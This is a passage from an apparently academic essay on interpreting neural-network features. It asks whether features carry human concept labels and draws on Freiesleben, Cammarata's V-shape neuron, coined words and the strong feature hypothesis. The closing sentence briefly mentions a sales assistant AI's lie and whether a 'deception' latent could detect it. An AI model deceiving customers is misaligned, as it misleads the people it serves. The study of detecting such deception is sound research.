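The views discussed so far allow that one of the human labels is exactly right, but others doubt this. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. The set of human concepts therefore changes over time, since "smartphone" was not one a century ago.

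He thinks networks learn both human and non-human concepts. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use shapes or shoelaces, as people do, or fine textures typical of sweaters, which predict the answer well but people don't use. His main evidence is adversarial examples, in which noise that people can't see makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Drawing on work by Ilyas and others, he argues that some of the patterns behind these errors are reliable on ordinary pictures, so they aren't merely faults. He speculates that there are more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

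A feature may stand for a concept that "dog" and "animal" both only approximate. Methods that start from examples supplied by people can't find such a concept. TCAV, for instance, needs pictures that show the concept, and people can't collect those for a concept they don't have.

Like Barez and colleagues, Freiesleben says a part of a model represents a concept only if it has both the right activations and the right effects. He notes that even the best examples published for Network Dissection had an intersection over union (IoU) of only about 0.3, and that the method counted a score of 0.04 as a match. In follow-up work, removing a class's units reduced accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average. This is evidence against single units representing these concepts, but not against a group of units doing so.

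Zhang and colleagues similarly hold that whether a feature has one meaning or several depends on the words available to describe it. When they mapped human concepts to sets of tokens in Gemma 2 2B and back, only 0.3% of the concepts mapped back to themselves.

Realists reply that approximations can still differ in quality. If "dog" misclassifies 10 images and "animal" misclassifies 500, "dog" is the better label even if no word fits perfectly. The lack of an exact word explains a tie only when the true concept lies between the two labels, or cuts across both in a way that makes their errors similar.

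### Cat faces, car fronts and the letter V

The neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts was once a standard example of unrelated concepts in one feature. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including himself, had misread such neurons. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

He thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. According to the same article, a revised version of the essay says the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

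A wider label always covers more examples, so the fact that "V shape" covers both cats and cars is not evidence for it by itself, since "visible object" covers them too. "V shape" is a better label because it correctly excludes rounded faces and includes the corner of a pool table, which "cat or car" leaves out.

*I Can See Everything*, a commentary with long extracts from the essay, includes Cammarata's advice to describe a neuron without using groups of nouns. It also quotes his example of a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. English has no single word for this feeling, but an ordinary phrase describes it, so a feature without a name may still have a human description.

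Other neurons start by detecting one pattern and come to detect related ones, which Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The label "iy" is too narrow for this neuron, and no obvious wider category fits it. Describing how the patterns are connected may be more accurate than naming any single concept.

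In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small offshoots, and that about another 7% have two related jobs. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed.

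The objection matters for nested labels because the number of jobs a neuron has depends on how broadly one describes them. A neuron active on dogs and cats has two jobs if the descriptions are "dogs" and "cats", but one if the description is "pets". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a later Goodfire paper that groups each neuron's activity by context and reason, and finds only one group for most neurons. The number of groups also depends on how broadly one defines a context. Finding one meaning for most neurons therefore doesn't show that those meanings are at the right level.

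### New words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts, and that people should coin new words to communicate across the difference. As a demonstration, they taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers. The longer version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper also refers to further work by Ayonrinde on teaching machine concepts to people.

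Suppose researchers coin the word "dax" for a feature and define a dax as anything that gives the feature a value above 5. The word fits the feature perfectly, but nobody can use it to predict how the feature will respond to a new kind of animal without running the network. To be useful as an explanation, the word needs a meaning that people can apply themselves.

If people learn the word from examples instead, they face the qua problem again. People who are shown four dogs and told that each is a dax won't know whether a cat is one. They need the same cats and lizards that would have separated "dog" from "animal", as well as borderline cases such as wolves. Hewitt and colleagues also want new words to be neither too detailed to reuse nor too general to be informative, so whoever coins a word still has to choose how general it is. A new word helps when the evidence shows a boundary that existing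 words miss, but coining one doesn't make up for missing evidence.

### Networks without separate features

All these views assume there is a feature to label. The strong feature hypothesis makes this assumption for the whole network. Under this hypothesis, everything a network computes with is a direction in activation space, and each direction has one meaning that people can understand on its own. A long enough list of labelled features would then completely describe the network.

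Critics of the hypothesis doubt that the world divides into simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" seems about as simple as "dog". The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict which of these a network should have as features. Adding more latents doesn't answer the question either, since a large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every training example. Such a dictionary would describe each example exactly but contain no general concepts.

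A feature's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. In small language models, some latents seem to help a particular circuit track whether a noun is singular or plural, although the inputs that activate them most strongly suggest a more specific concept. The narrower label fits those inputs, the wider one fits the latents' role in that circuit, and a third might fit their role in another. Other variables, such as a counter of how often a network has repeated a step, may have no label in terms of inputs.

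Some abilities may involve no separate feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, where a system behaves as if it followed a rule that no part of it encodes. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because of a long search through possible games, without any internal value that stands for the reason. Likewise, a network might treat dogs and cats alike through many small adjustments that never combine into an "animal" feature. It would then be a mistake to ask whether any one of those adjustments means "dog" or "animal".

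Even where single neurons have clear meanings, the network may depend on many at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The neurons may still have meanings, but an account of one prediction may have to combine a great many of them. Nanda warns that knowing part of what each neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture.

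A realist doesn't need the strong hypothesis to study a particular feature. If a feature is active on dogs and affects later layers, a researcher can test it on cats. If there is no such feature, the researcher can test a group of neurons, a region of activation space or the behaviour of the whole network. The question of whether the network treats cats like dogs in a given task has an answer even if no single component means "animal".

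### Reporting a range of labels

When the evidence supports several labels, realists can also report all of them. If tests leave "dog", "canine" and "mammal" as candidates for a feature, a researcher can rely on the predictions that are the same under all three labels without choosing one.

| Input | dog | canine | mammal | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spaniel | active | active | active | active |
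| wolf | silent | active | active | open |
| cat | silent | silent | active | open |
| lizard | silent | silent | silent | silent |

If the choice between "dog" and "canine" is only underdetermined, the researcher can assign each label a probability and update it after testing the feature on wolves. If the choice is indeterminate, such probabilities would be misleading because there is no correct label. The researcher could instead report how well each label fits. For a feature that is fully active on dogs and half active on wolves, an accurate report gives both activation levels and doesn't treat the labels as rival guesses.

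The report would leave open whether the latent that might stand for "deception" or "fiction about deception" covers the sales assistant's lie, and nobody should yet rely on the latent to detect that lie.
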